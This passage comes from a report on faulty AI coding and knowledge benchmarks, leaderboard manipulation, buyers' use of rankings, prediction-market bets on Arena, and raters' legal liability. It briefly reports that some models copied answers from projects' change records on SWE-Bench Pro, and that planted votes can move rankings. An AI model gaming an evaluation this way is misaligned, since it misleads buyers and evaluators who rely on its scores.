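When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its announcement described a few of the faulty tasks but did not list them all, so others could not simply recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. The announcement also gave the share of tasks audited and the share of those that were faulty, but did not multiply the two to show what share of the whole benchmark had been found faulty. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, asked whether a quarter of the questions had been wrong all along.

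The academics who created SWE-bench still run the official leaderboard. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed their decision to test the current models themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. Ofir Press, one of the creators, said on Hacker News in April that the benchmark was saturated and pointed to newer ones. But in June the benchmark's page on the SWE-bench site still said that human reviewers had checked that the descriptions were clear and the tests correct. In November the home page listed the same 500 tasks and did not mention the audit. The team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its harness may not be comparable, but it does not flag the known faults in its tasks.

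Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is more helpful because it labels the benchmark "Flawed" and includes a dated list of changes. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, so the page now shows only results from the new version by default. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated, a label that directs readers elsewhere but doesn't disclose that some tasks were defective. Nobody appears to have corrected the scores that developers announced in 2024 and 2025.

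A laboratory following ISO/IEC 17025 would have had to consider recalling its earlier results. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposed criteria and a procedure for retiring or updating flawed benchmarks. It argued that, without a regulatory duty to reassess benchmarks, the market keeps using old ones out of inertia. In this case publishers did react, but each in its own way, and the official site had the least informative notice.

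OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation about five months later after auditing the benchmark. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published the audit in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate panel of engineers confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. The true figure may be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks.

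According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all records made after the problem was reported. Other researchers have since published a SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites in its work on detecting tests that demand too much.

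OpenAI deserves credit for publishing two audits that undercut its own advice. But it competes with companies whose models these benchmarks rank, and it decided what to audit and when. Its evidence of the faults looks strong, though an independent auditor might have started elsewhere, for example with the tests on which OpenAI's models did best.

### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts. They meant it to be the last academic test of its kind that AI would need. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested them on the biology and chemistry questions. It had people and AI review those questions and estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent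 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who originally checked the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to verify the answers fully.

The makers ran their own check and reported in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of a set of health-related questions. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong. *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

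Errors of this size matter more as models improve. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 82%. This hardly affects the ranking while the leaders score 25%, but near 82% a model can raise its score only by matching the wrong answers. The makers published their error estimate in the paper. Most people see the benchmark as one line in a launch announcement or one component of an index, so they are unlikely to learn about the estimate.

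### Secrecy and scrutiny

FutureHouse and METR could find these problems because they could read the questions. But because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, models could also memorise them. FrontierMath's questions, by contrast, were private, and Epoch AI corrected or removed a large share of them only in June 2026, about 19 months after release. Making questions public does not guarantee quick correction either, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported the full extent of its faults.

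In the October 2026 simulation by Dave and colleagues, private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks, but not all. Keeping a test private does not make it more relevant, which may help to explain the exceptions. A provider should therefore check whether keeping a particular test private makes its scores more informative.

UK AISI reported that NAAIMES members regarded what to share as an open question. Canada's later post, published by ISED, proposes openness by default but makes an exception for test questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that providers have to withhold a large proportion of a test to make much difference. It also distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers, each of which may need a different level of detail. This is a sensible compromise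 because it lets someone outside the provider inspect a private test without making it public.

The held-out questions can also reveal contamination. If a model does much better on a test's public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public questions. The private set must be large enough for the comparison to work. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public questions of a 500-question test and 70% on the private ones. If only 50 questions are private, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 13 points, so the difference could be chance. With 250 private questions, the margin falls to about 7.5 points, and the 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

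### Escrow, outside audits and delayed release

With escrow, a provider would deposit the questions, answers and scoring code with a third party whenever it released a new version of a test. It could not alter an answer key after a complaint without leaving evidence. A developer that disputed its score could ask the third party to let an expert examine the questions at issue. A cheaper alternative is to publish a digital fingerprint of the files, which could later show that they had not changed but would not let anyone inspect them. Under either measure, someone would still have to check the test for errors.

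An outside audit looks for faulty questions, and it can start with a small sample. If 5% of a large test's questions are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Measuring the error rate accurately takes a larger sample. Even with 100 questions and a true rate of 16%, the estimate would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The sample has to be random, because auditing the tasks that one model failed, as OpenAI did, will mostly find tests that are too strict. The auditor should also publish the number of faults and their effect on the ranking, even if the questions stay secret.

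Cost is less of an obstacle to auditing than it was. OpenAI's automated filter flagged suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of them. Auditors could use similar tools to choose tasks for closer review, in addition to a random sample. But if the tool comes from a company on the leaderboard, the audit may expose private questions to that company, so the auditor would need either a model it can run itself or a binding promise from the model's provider not to keep the data.

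The auditor also needs to be independent of the ranked developers. ISED suggests that impartial organisations, including the government institutes in NAAIMES, could hold private test sets and run the evaluations. NIST's new testing programme is a step in this direction, though PYMNTS reports that it currently focuses on models that interpret images as well as text.

With delayed release, a provider keeps questions private while they count toward a ranking and publishes them after retiring them. Outsiders can then check the old scores, and the provider knows in advance that they will. Artificial Analysis, for example, could publish the AA-Briefcase tasks once it has replaced them. But the provider must keep writing new questions. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, added problems every quarter but has released no public set since its July to September 2025 set, according to *Beyond Passing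 Tests*. Two other coding benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still add tasks.

Delayed release also means that buyers may sign a contract months before anyone can read the questions. The later release would help them only if the provider then attached a correction to the affected scores. Arena keeps a public changelog, but a buyer who has already acted on a score may not return to read it. Providers could let readers subscribe to corrections for the benchmarks they use, much as manufacturers contact registered owners about a product recall.

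## How do buyers use rankings?

A flawed ranking harms buyers only if they act on it. Artificial Analysis says thousands of enterprises consult its site daily, but that does not show what they bought. A few small interview studies and several surveys by investors give better evidence of how buyers use rankings. They suggest that specialists mostly use rankings to choose which models to try, and that raw scores tempt some buyers to choose the top-ranked model.

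### What people who choose models say

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight who worked on products, eight researchers and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models with one another. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. An AI engineer said that if every model scores between 70% and 80% on a test of legal work, the buyer still does not know whether to rely on them or wait for something better.

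Most of the interviewees built or studied AI systems, so they knew far more than an ordinary customer. Hardy and colleagues found them through professional networks, referrals and social media. The researchers published the work at a conference in 2025 but did the interviews in September 2024, before Arena became a company.

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The paper's main finding is that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as "weak priors" to narrow the search. By its own counts, however, only three of the eight described using a leaderboard as a filter. The finding probably holds for the few who knew leaderboards well.

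All eight also preferred rankings based on users' votes over rankings based on fixed tests, because they could picture what a vote meant. One said that a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, meant nothing to them. The interviewer had shown them examples of both kinds of ranking, so for some this was a first impression. Vote-based rankings may therefore have the most influence on people who know least about testing.

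The best evidence on a public buyer comes from the City of Amsterdam. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 city staff, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and did not know the tests behind them. They also said raw scores would make them more inclined to take the highest-scoring model and overlook others that might do the job equally well. The staff were describing what they expected to do, not actual purchases, but theirs is the clearest description of choosing a model by rank in any of the three studies.

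The city responded by building its own comparison of more than 30 models. It covers factuality, honesty, bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data, and replaces the raw quality scores with a scale from 1 to 5. No model was best on everything. An advisory board of the city's staff experts rated inclusion highest, while 429 users of the city's chatbot rated quality and factuality well ahead of inclusion, so an index with a single set of weights could not have suited both groups.

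Amsterdam is now a benchmark provider for its own staff, but it still depends on tests made by others. Samson and colleagues use samples of 100 questions from each existing test, partly to save computing power. An error in one of those tests could affect the city's rating, and a civil servant looking at a five-point scale would be unlikely to notice it.

### What companies tell investors

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries in 2025 and interviewed more than 25 corporate buyers, according to AI Native Landscape's *The $-Per-Week CIO*. A summary of the results, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025), describes outside benchmarks such as LM Arena as a key filter in procurement, alongside companies' own evaluations. This is direct evidence that large companies shortlist by rank, but it comes from an interested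 party, because Andreessen Horowitz led Arena's first funding round within weeks of the survey.

A later a16z survey covered 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The specific use mattered most in choosing a model, TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now* reports. Many companies kept older OpenAI models because they "work well enough", and switching was becoming more expensive, according to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Such companies may use a ranking to choose a model once, then keep that model for years.

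Large companies are not always good at testing, either. Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026*, a survey of more than 100 business leaders, found that most teams had no systematic way to evaluate models, particularly for specialised tasks on which general benchmarks are "meaningless". Sierra Ventures invests in start-ups, which gives it a reason to look for unmet needs, but the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint about general benchmarks.

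### Shortlisting and deciding

How a ranking error affects buyers depends on how they use the ranking. Someone who buys the top model is affected by any error that changes first place. Someone who tests the top five is unaffected if first and second swap, but may never try a good model that the ranking wrongly put sixth. That buyer will probably not find out about the error, and the model's developer loses a possible sale.

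Errors of this size occur. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena, the copies landed five places apart. A buyer who made a shortlist from the rankings could have included one copy and excluded the other. Careful testing of the shortlisted models would not have revealed the mistake, because the excluded copy would not have been tested.

### Who can check for themselves

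A buyer can try most models cheaply, and seven of the eight Waterloo researchers relied heavily on such trials. A quick trial shows whether a model is hopeless at a job, but it is a poor way to compare good models or find rare errors. A model that makes a serious mistake on one task in a hundred has about a 60% chance of completing 50 trial tasks without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

Comparing two good models takes much more work. Suppose one succeeds on 80% of a firm's tasks and the other on 75%, and the firm tries each on n tasks. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

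1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/n + 0.75 × 0.25/n)

With 100 tasks per model, the margin of error is about 12 points, more than twice the gap between the two models. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 530 tasks per model. If a member of staff needs five minutes to mark each answer, marking both models' answers takes 89 hours. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, but someone still has to write the tasks and know the right answers. The firm would also have to repeat the exercise for each new model.

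A bank or a big software company can afford to test models itself, and can also pay Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis for a custom test. Amsterdam could run its own tests because it had its own AI staff. A ten-person accountancy firm usually cannot, and may have nobody who can tell a subtly wrong answer from a right one. Having people who can judge the work matters more than size, so a small software company can test a coding model better than a large retailer can test one that drafts contracts.

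### Bets that settle on Arena's ranking

Interviews and surveys record what buyers say about their choices. A tender that required a minimum score would be stronger evidence, because it would put in writing what the buyer relied on. Two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, write a ranking into contracts, but for bettors, not buyers of AI. Both use Arena's text leaderboard to decide who has the best AI model, and their contracts pay $1 if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the terms for December 2026.

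| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader picks | One named model | A company |
| Time of the check on December 31 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Main criterion | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| If there is a tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher score, including unrounded values, then alphabetical order of company |

"UB" stands for upper bound, the best place in a model's rank spread, so several models can share first place. Kalshi then pays out on the model with the highest score, even though the shared rank means the votes do not clearly separate the models. Both markets also use the ranking without style control, Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Long, heavily formatted answers, like those of Meta's experimental Llama 4 model, can therefore affect who wins a bet on the "best" AI.

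DeFi Rate's monthly figures add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. The busiest month was December 2025, with $36 million on Polymarket. These totals overstate the money at risk, because the same contract can change hands many times and Kalshi's figures count each contract at its full $1 value. DeFi Rate promotes the exchanges to its readers, though its numbers come from the exchanges' own data. Traders also make longer-term bets, and by August 14, 2026, they had exchanged more than $8.72 million on Kalshi over which company would lead at the end of the year, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026).

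Struct's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut* describes a Polymarket contract on the score of the next Gemini model to join the Arena leaderboard. Only 20 people had traded the contract, which settles at noon on the day after the model appears. If Google has published the best of several variants, that is when the score is most likely to be too high. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on the coding average published by another provider, LiveBench, which regularly rewrites its benchmark questions.

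### Corrections that come after the payout

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for its contracts on named models, excludes leaderboard revisions made after a contract expires. If Arena found planted votes later that day and corrected the ranking, the payout would stand. Something similar has already happened with a music chart. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Spotify removed 500,000 fraudulent streams of the song "Earrings", moving it from first place to fourth. By then Kalshi had paid the people who bet on the song reaching number one, according to *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the security company Castle. Nobody has publicly proved that bettors bought the streams.

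There appears to be no public dispute over a contract settled by Arena's ranking. If one arose, Kalshi would decide it internally, while Polymarket would refer it to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token, most of them anonymous. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one in five such disputes over a year.

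Kalshi traders have some incentive to manipulate rankings, but it is limited. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms for bets on companies, sets the threshold for closer scrutiny, called the accountability level, at 25,000 contracts per trader. Someone who bought that many at 40 cents would spend $10,000 and gain $15,000 if the chosen company came first. Polymarket's larger trading volumes could make a more expensive manipulation campaign worthwhile. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used Arena data to show that planted votes, strategic entries and strategic prompts can all move models substantially. Its dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard, which would take more votes to shift.

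Inside knowledge is a simpler way to win a bet. Developers that test models privately on Arena see the scores before the public does, as do some Arena staff. No known case of insider betting involves a leaderboard, but there are close parallels. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by a certain date. OpenAI later banned employees from betting on confidential information and fired one who did, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using company secrets to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket bets about search trends (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026).

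The bets also spread the ranking to people who never visit Arena. In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, a Kalshi spokesperson called the company's markets a "source of truth" about AI progress. Readers of such odds may mistake them for an independent forecast of which company has the best AI, but the traders are only predicting what Arena's leaderboard will show.

### The facts that bear on a legal duty

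Whether a provider owes anything to the people who use its ranking depends partly on who those people are, what they use the ranking for, what the provider knows about them, and how the provider makes money.

| Who relies | For what | Does the provider know? | Does the provider profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that run their own trials | Choosing which models to try | Yes, and it may know subscribers by name | Yes, where it sells subscriptions or custom tests |
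| Buyers who cannot test | Choosing which model to buy | It can expect this, but does not know who they are | Indirectly, since a large audience makes a high rank worth more to developers |
| Traders | Winning a bet | Nobody has to tell it | The exchanges collect any trading fees |

A company that subscribes to Artificial Analysis has a contract with it and often has staff who can test models themselves. Being able to run its own tests may make it harder for the company to show justifiable reliance, the legal requirement that acting on a statement was reasonable. A small firm that buys the top model on a free leaderboard has a stronger claim to have depended on the ranking, but the provider does not know the firm exists.

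Arena would find it hard to deny that it expected companies to base purchases on its rankings, because its own lead investor had published a survey naming LM Arena as a procurement filter. Arena has a better argument about the traders, since, as Castle points out, an exchange can settle bets on a public ranking without asking the company that publishes it. But after about $200 million of trading, Arena almost certainly knows that money depends on what its leaderboard shows at 10 a.m. and noon on the last day of the month.

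## Can a buyer or a ranked developer sue over a flawed ranking?

There is no known lawsuit against an AI benchmark provider over a ranking, but courts have decided many claims against people who rate other things, including shoes, software, ski bindings and bonds. Going by those cases, a buyer who relied on a free leaderboard would usually lose. A paying customer would have a better claim, but could recover only up to any limit set in its contract. A developer would have to prove more than that its rank was wrong.

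### What a buyer has to prove

In the United States, the buyer's most likely claim is negligent misrepresentation. The California Court of Appeal's *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989) defines this as making a false statement that one honestly believes, without reasonable grounds for the belief. Many states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under section 552, a buyer would have to show that:

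- the provider supplied false information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest
- the information was for the guidance of others in their business transactions
- the provider did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it
- the buyer relied on it, and the reliance was justifiable
- the reliance caused a financial loss

The buyer must also belong to a limited group that the provider meant to guide, or that the provider knew its client meant to guide. The loss must come from the kind of transaction the provider had in mind. The provider is not liable to strangers just because it could foresee that they would rely on the information. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason for this limit in *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case about a careless auditor. He warned that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an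 indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Courts can apply the limit strictly, as a case about chicken shows. Carol Leining bought Foster Farms chicken, which cost more than its rivals, because the label carried the logo "American Humane Certified". According to Justia, a legal database, she sued both the producer and the certifier, alleging that the certification meant nothing. McConnell (2021), a lawyer who defends product makers, recounts her argument that the logo targeted a small group, shoppers who care about animal welfare. The California court answered that the certifier had addressed the general public and that anyone could buy the chicken. A leaderboard's readers would get the same answer if they argued that the site is meant for businesses choosing an AI model, because anyone can open it.

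McConnell notes that suits against credit-rating agencies depend on a similar distinction. Agencies tend to escape liability when the investment was on sale to the general public, but may be liable when it was offered to a limited set of qualified investors. In 2009, for example, a federal judge in New York let Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank proceed with its suit against rating agencies whose ratings had gone to a select group of investors.

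The limit is much looser for knowingly false statements. Under section 531 of the Restatement, someone who makes one is liable to everyone they had reason to expect would act on it. A provider that publishes a score it knows to be wrong could therefore owe compensation to thousands of people it never dealt with, though it would owe them nothing if the error were honest.

### When a seal creates a duty

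The best American precedent for a buyer is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), decided by the California Court of Appeal. A woman said she had bought a pair of shoes because they carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and had slipped in them on her kitchen floor the same day because they were slippery. Hearst, which published Good Housekeeping magazine, let advertisers use the seal and told readers it had satisfied itself that the products were "good ones". She alleged that Hearst had not tested the shoes, or had tested them carelessly. The court held that Hearst owed shoppers a duty of care, even though it had no contract with them, because it had lent its reputation to a product for its own profit, to persuade people to buy it.

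Hearst argued that "good ones" was just an opinion. The court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested third party with superior knowledge, and someone in that position can be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact. The shopper also wanted Hearst held liable for every defective pair, but the court refused because an endorser who checks samples does not vouch for each shoe.

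Later cases narrowed the ruling. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine was not liable to a reader merely for carrying an advertisement. In *Yanase*, a guest's family sued a motoring club after an attacker shot him dead at a motel listed in its guidebook. They lost because the guide had made no claim about the neighbourhood's safety. A leaderboard provider would have a similar defence if a model it ranked first for coding leaked a client's files.

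Arena's leaderboard is like the Good Housekeeping seal in that Arena presents itself as neutral, earns money from the developers it ranks, and knows that they advertise their ranks. But developers do not have to buy anything to appear on the leaderboard, and Arena does not tell anyone that a model is good enough to buy. *Hanberry* also rests on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm, so section 311 will not help a company that has only wasted money on a model. Severson & Werson, a law firm, explains that Leining could not use it because she had suffered no injury.

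The German magazine *Focus Gesundheit* rates doctors and charges them an annual fee to display its seal. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof betont strenge Regeln für Ärzte-Testsiegel* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that paid health-related seals must be based on a correct and clear test procedure and must themselves state any limits on what they mean. A lower court still has to decide whether the magazine's seals misled patients. By this reasoning, a leaderboard that sold a "No. 1" badge to the developer of a medical model might have to print the test's limits on the badge.

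### When is a ranking a fact?

US constitutional law protects opinions, so a claim over a published ranking can fail before a court considers whether the provider was careless. The software company ZL Technologies sued the research firm Gartner for placing it among the "Niche Players" in its Magic Quadrant, a chart of technology vendors. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that the placement was an opinion. It considered whether the general tenor of the reports suggested that Gartner was not asserting facts, whether Gartner used figurative or exaggerated language, and whether the placement could be proved true or false.

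Gartner won largely because its method was subjective. It rated vendors on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Only one of the fifteen categories behind those ratings directly concerned the vendor's product or service, and there was no sign that Gartner had tested any products. It relied on conversations with customers and on references that vendors supplied. An AI benchmark provider, by contrast, tests the product and publishes the result to a decimal place. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is also non-precedential, so other judges need not follow it.

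A ranking usually mixes several kinds of statement, and a court would probably treat them differently.

| Published statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The model solved 59.1% of the tasks" | Fact, which the logs can confirm or refute |
| "We test every public model by the same method" | Fact, if the method is specific enough to check |
| "The model scores 53 on our index" | The arithmetic is fact and the choice of weights is opinion |
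| "This is the most intelligent model" | Opinion, unless it implies a false fact |
| "Our research is independent and objective" | Probably puffery, meaning vague praise that no court will enforce |

The last row comes from the earlier stage of the Gartner case, in which the trial court treated Gartner's claims of "high quality, independent and objective research" as puffery (Tushnet, 2009, *software ranking mere opinion not fact*). A court could also treat a leaderboard's general promise of neutrality as puffery. LMArena's promise to use one method for every public model is more specific and therefore easier to enforce.

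Some faults are harder to classify. When SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct code, a model's 70% pass rate was literally true but falsely implied that the other 30% of its solutions were wrong. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be actionable if it implies a false fact, so a provider could not rely on literal truth alone. Changing an index's weights can affect the ranking more, but it is much safer legally because no one can prove a weight true or false.

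These rules reward vagueness to some extent. A firm that ranks AI models by impression has less to fear from a lawsuit than one that runs 500 tasks and publishes the results. The more careful firm could use its logs to defend itself, but it would still have to pay a lawyer to present them.

### The Australian councils and their AAA notes

The clearest case of a rater losing in court to investors who relied on its rating but had not hired it comes from Australia. In 2006 the bank ABN AMRO created complicated securities called Rembrandt notes and paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's to rate them. The agency gave them AAA, its highest grade. Local councils in New South Wales bought the notes through a financial adviser and lost more than 90% of what they invested in the financial crisis.

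In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. Standard & Poor's had, for instance, accepted ABN AMRO's figure for market volatility, which was far too low, without calculating its own. The agency appealed and lost in 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council*. The judges accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that by giving one an agency also implies that it has reasonable grounds for the opinion and has formed it with reasonable care. They also found misleading conduct under Australian statute, which does not depend on a duty of care.

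Standard & Poor's owed the councils a duty because it knew that ABN AMRO wanted the rating to show to investors, and because those investors could not do the analysis themselves. The agency did not know the councils' names, but its liability was not indeterminate, because only buyers of this one issue of notes could claim and the notes had a fixed total value.

Most AI buyers likewise cannot repeat the tests. But a public leaderboard covers hundreds of models for an unlimited number of readers, and the provider cannot know how much money depends on it. The duty would be easier to establish if a developer commissioned a report on its model and gave it to twenty prospective customers. The evaluator would then know what the report was for and roughly who would read it, much as Standard & Poor's did. American courts could reach the same result under section 552, which covers people the provider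 knows will receive the information from its client.

### Disclaimers and paid contracts

Website terms of use commonly say that the content is provided "as is" and is not advice, and that the owner accepts little or no liability. Such terms may not bind people who visit a free leaderboard. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a bookseller's terms, linked at the bottom of each page, did not bind a customer who had never clicked to accept them.

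Even if a disclaimer isn't a contract, it can help the provider because it bears on whether the reader reasonably relied on the ranking. Gartner's warning that its opinions could change without notice counted in its favour. But courts also consider what else the provider has told people. Standard & Poor's had warned readers not to base investment decisions on its ratings and still lost. The Good Housekeeping seal promised only a replacement or refund, and *Hanberry* held that this did not limit the publisher's liability for an injury. Artificial Analysis would have the same difficulty arguing that nobody should choose a model by its rankings, because it says its purpose is to help businesses choose.

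Specific warnings are more useful to both sides. If a provider states that its index consists mainly of English text tasks, a Brazilian call centre would know that the index does not measure what it needs, and could hardly claim later that the provider had misled it about Portuguese.

A paying customer's contract creates the duty, so the customer does not have to prove that it belongs to a limited group. A provider of testing services normally has to use reasonable care and skill, even if the contract does not mention it. But business contracts often cap damages, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and American courts generally enforce such caps between companies except in cases of fraud. Courts may also reject a negligence claim for a loss that the contract already covers. If the contract states that it is the whole agreement, the customer may be unable to rely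 on promises of neutrality from the provider's website.

### What a ranked developer can claim

In the United States, a developer whose product was scored too low would sue for product disparagement, also called trade libel. It would have to prove that the provider made a false statement of fact about the developer's product, that the provider knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the statement caused the developer to lose specific sales. An honest scoring bug would not meet the second requirement.

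Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a loudspeaker review that said the instruments seemed to wander "about the room", when the reviewers had really heard them move along the wall between the speakers. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled against Bose because this inaccuracy did not prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Suzuki got further with its lawsuit over a 1988 magazine review that said its Samurai rolled over easily. The car had stayed upright on the magazine's usual test course, but it tipped up after the testers changed the course. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find that they had rigged the test, and the two sides settled in 2004 without payment.

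The Suzuki case shows the legal risk a provider takes when it redesigns a test after seeing the results. A developer that lost its place when Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026 would have a weak claim, because saturation and gaming are legitimate reasons for a revision. The claim would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff had tried different weights until a particular model fell. If the lawsuit survived an early motion to dismiss, the developer could demand those messages, which readers of the leaderboard cannot do.

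### Germany's latitude for honest testers

German courts have dealt with comparative testing for decades, mostly in cases against Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation that the state set up in 1964. BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a 2011 guide that Germany's main industry association wrote for manufacturers, explains the leading case. A maker of safety ski bindings sued over a test published in 1969. The maker argued that there were no established scientific principles for testing bindings, that the foundation had departed from its original test plan, and that its selection of products was unrepresentative.

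The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claim in December 1975. It held that a tester must be neutral and expert and must make an honest effort to be correct, but that the result need not be correct. The tester may set its own criteria as long as its choice of methods and its conclusions are defensible. Deliberate misjudgments and a deliberately one-sided selection of products are unlawful. A Bavarian decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2023) restates essentially the same test.

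Under German tort law, a manufacturer cannot complain merely because the tester marked a rival too generously, so a developer probably could not sue over being overtaken by Meta's customised Llama 4 model. In 1987 the same court let Stiftung Warentest fail garden shredders overall because they had failed on safety, and said that the foundation could demand more than the official DIN standards did. A German court would probably also accept AutomationBench's rule that a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a single prohibition.

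It is less clear that a commercial leaderboard would count as neutral. Stiftung Warentest has a public mission and advisory bodies that include consumers, manufacturers and neutral experts. A German court would have to decide whether a provider can be neutral when the developers it ranks are also major customers. Disclosing the developers' payments would help the provider's case.

German law gives buyers less protection. A reader who wastes money because of a bad rating has suffered a purely financial loss, which the general rule on negligence does not cover. Under the civil code, a person who gives advice is also not liable for the consequences of following it, unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. A manufacturer is better protected than its customers, because the courts protect an established business from unlawful interference.

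### The smoke detector case

When BDI published its guide in 2011, no final judgment had ordered Stiftung Warentest to pay damages, but that is effectively no longer true. In 2020 the foundation rated a smoke detector made by the Berlin company Pyrexx "mangelhaft" (inadequate) because three of the four units tested had not sounded in time. Haufe's *Stiftung Warentest haftet für unrichtige Testergebnisse* reports that Pyrexx saw the results before publication and sent back passing results from other accredited laboratories. The foundation consulted its outside laboratory, which declared the test valid without repeating it, and then published the grade.

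The laboratory had followed an internal instruction that departed from the foundation's test programme, and its test fires had fallen below the limits in the official standard. The foundation did not know this. It withdrew the grade in 2024, according to taz's *Stiftung Warentest haftet für Folgen von fehlerhaftem Test*. By then Pyrexx's sales had collapsed, and it had laid off a third of its staff. Pyrexx claimed €7.7 million.

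On April 23, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held the foundation liable for failing to investigate well-founded doubts. It rejected the trial court's view that the foundation was liable for the laboratory's mistake. A lower court still has to set the amount. The foundation accepted the decision and welcomed the ruling on the laboratory's mistake. It had said earlier that liability for outside laboratories could make independent testing impossible.

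This is the most useful precedent for AI benchmarks, because they depend so much on other companies' tests, judges and hosting services. If a faulty host cuts off a model's answers and the benchmark provider doesn't know about the fault, the provider would probably not be liable. But if the developer sends logs showing that the same model does far better through another interface, and the provider publishes the low score without checking, the Frankfurt reasoning would count against the provider. It would need to rerun some tasks or find out why the results differ, not just ask the host whether everything was in order.

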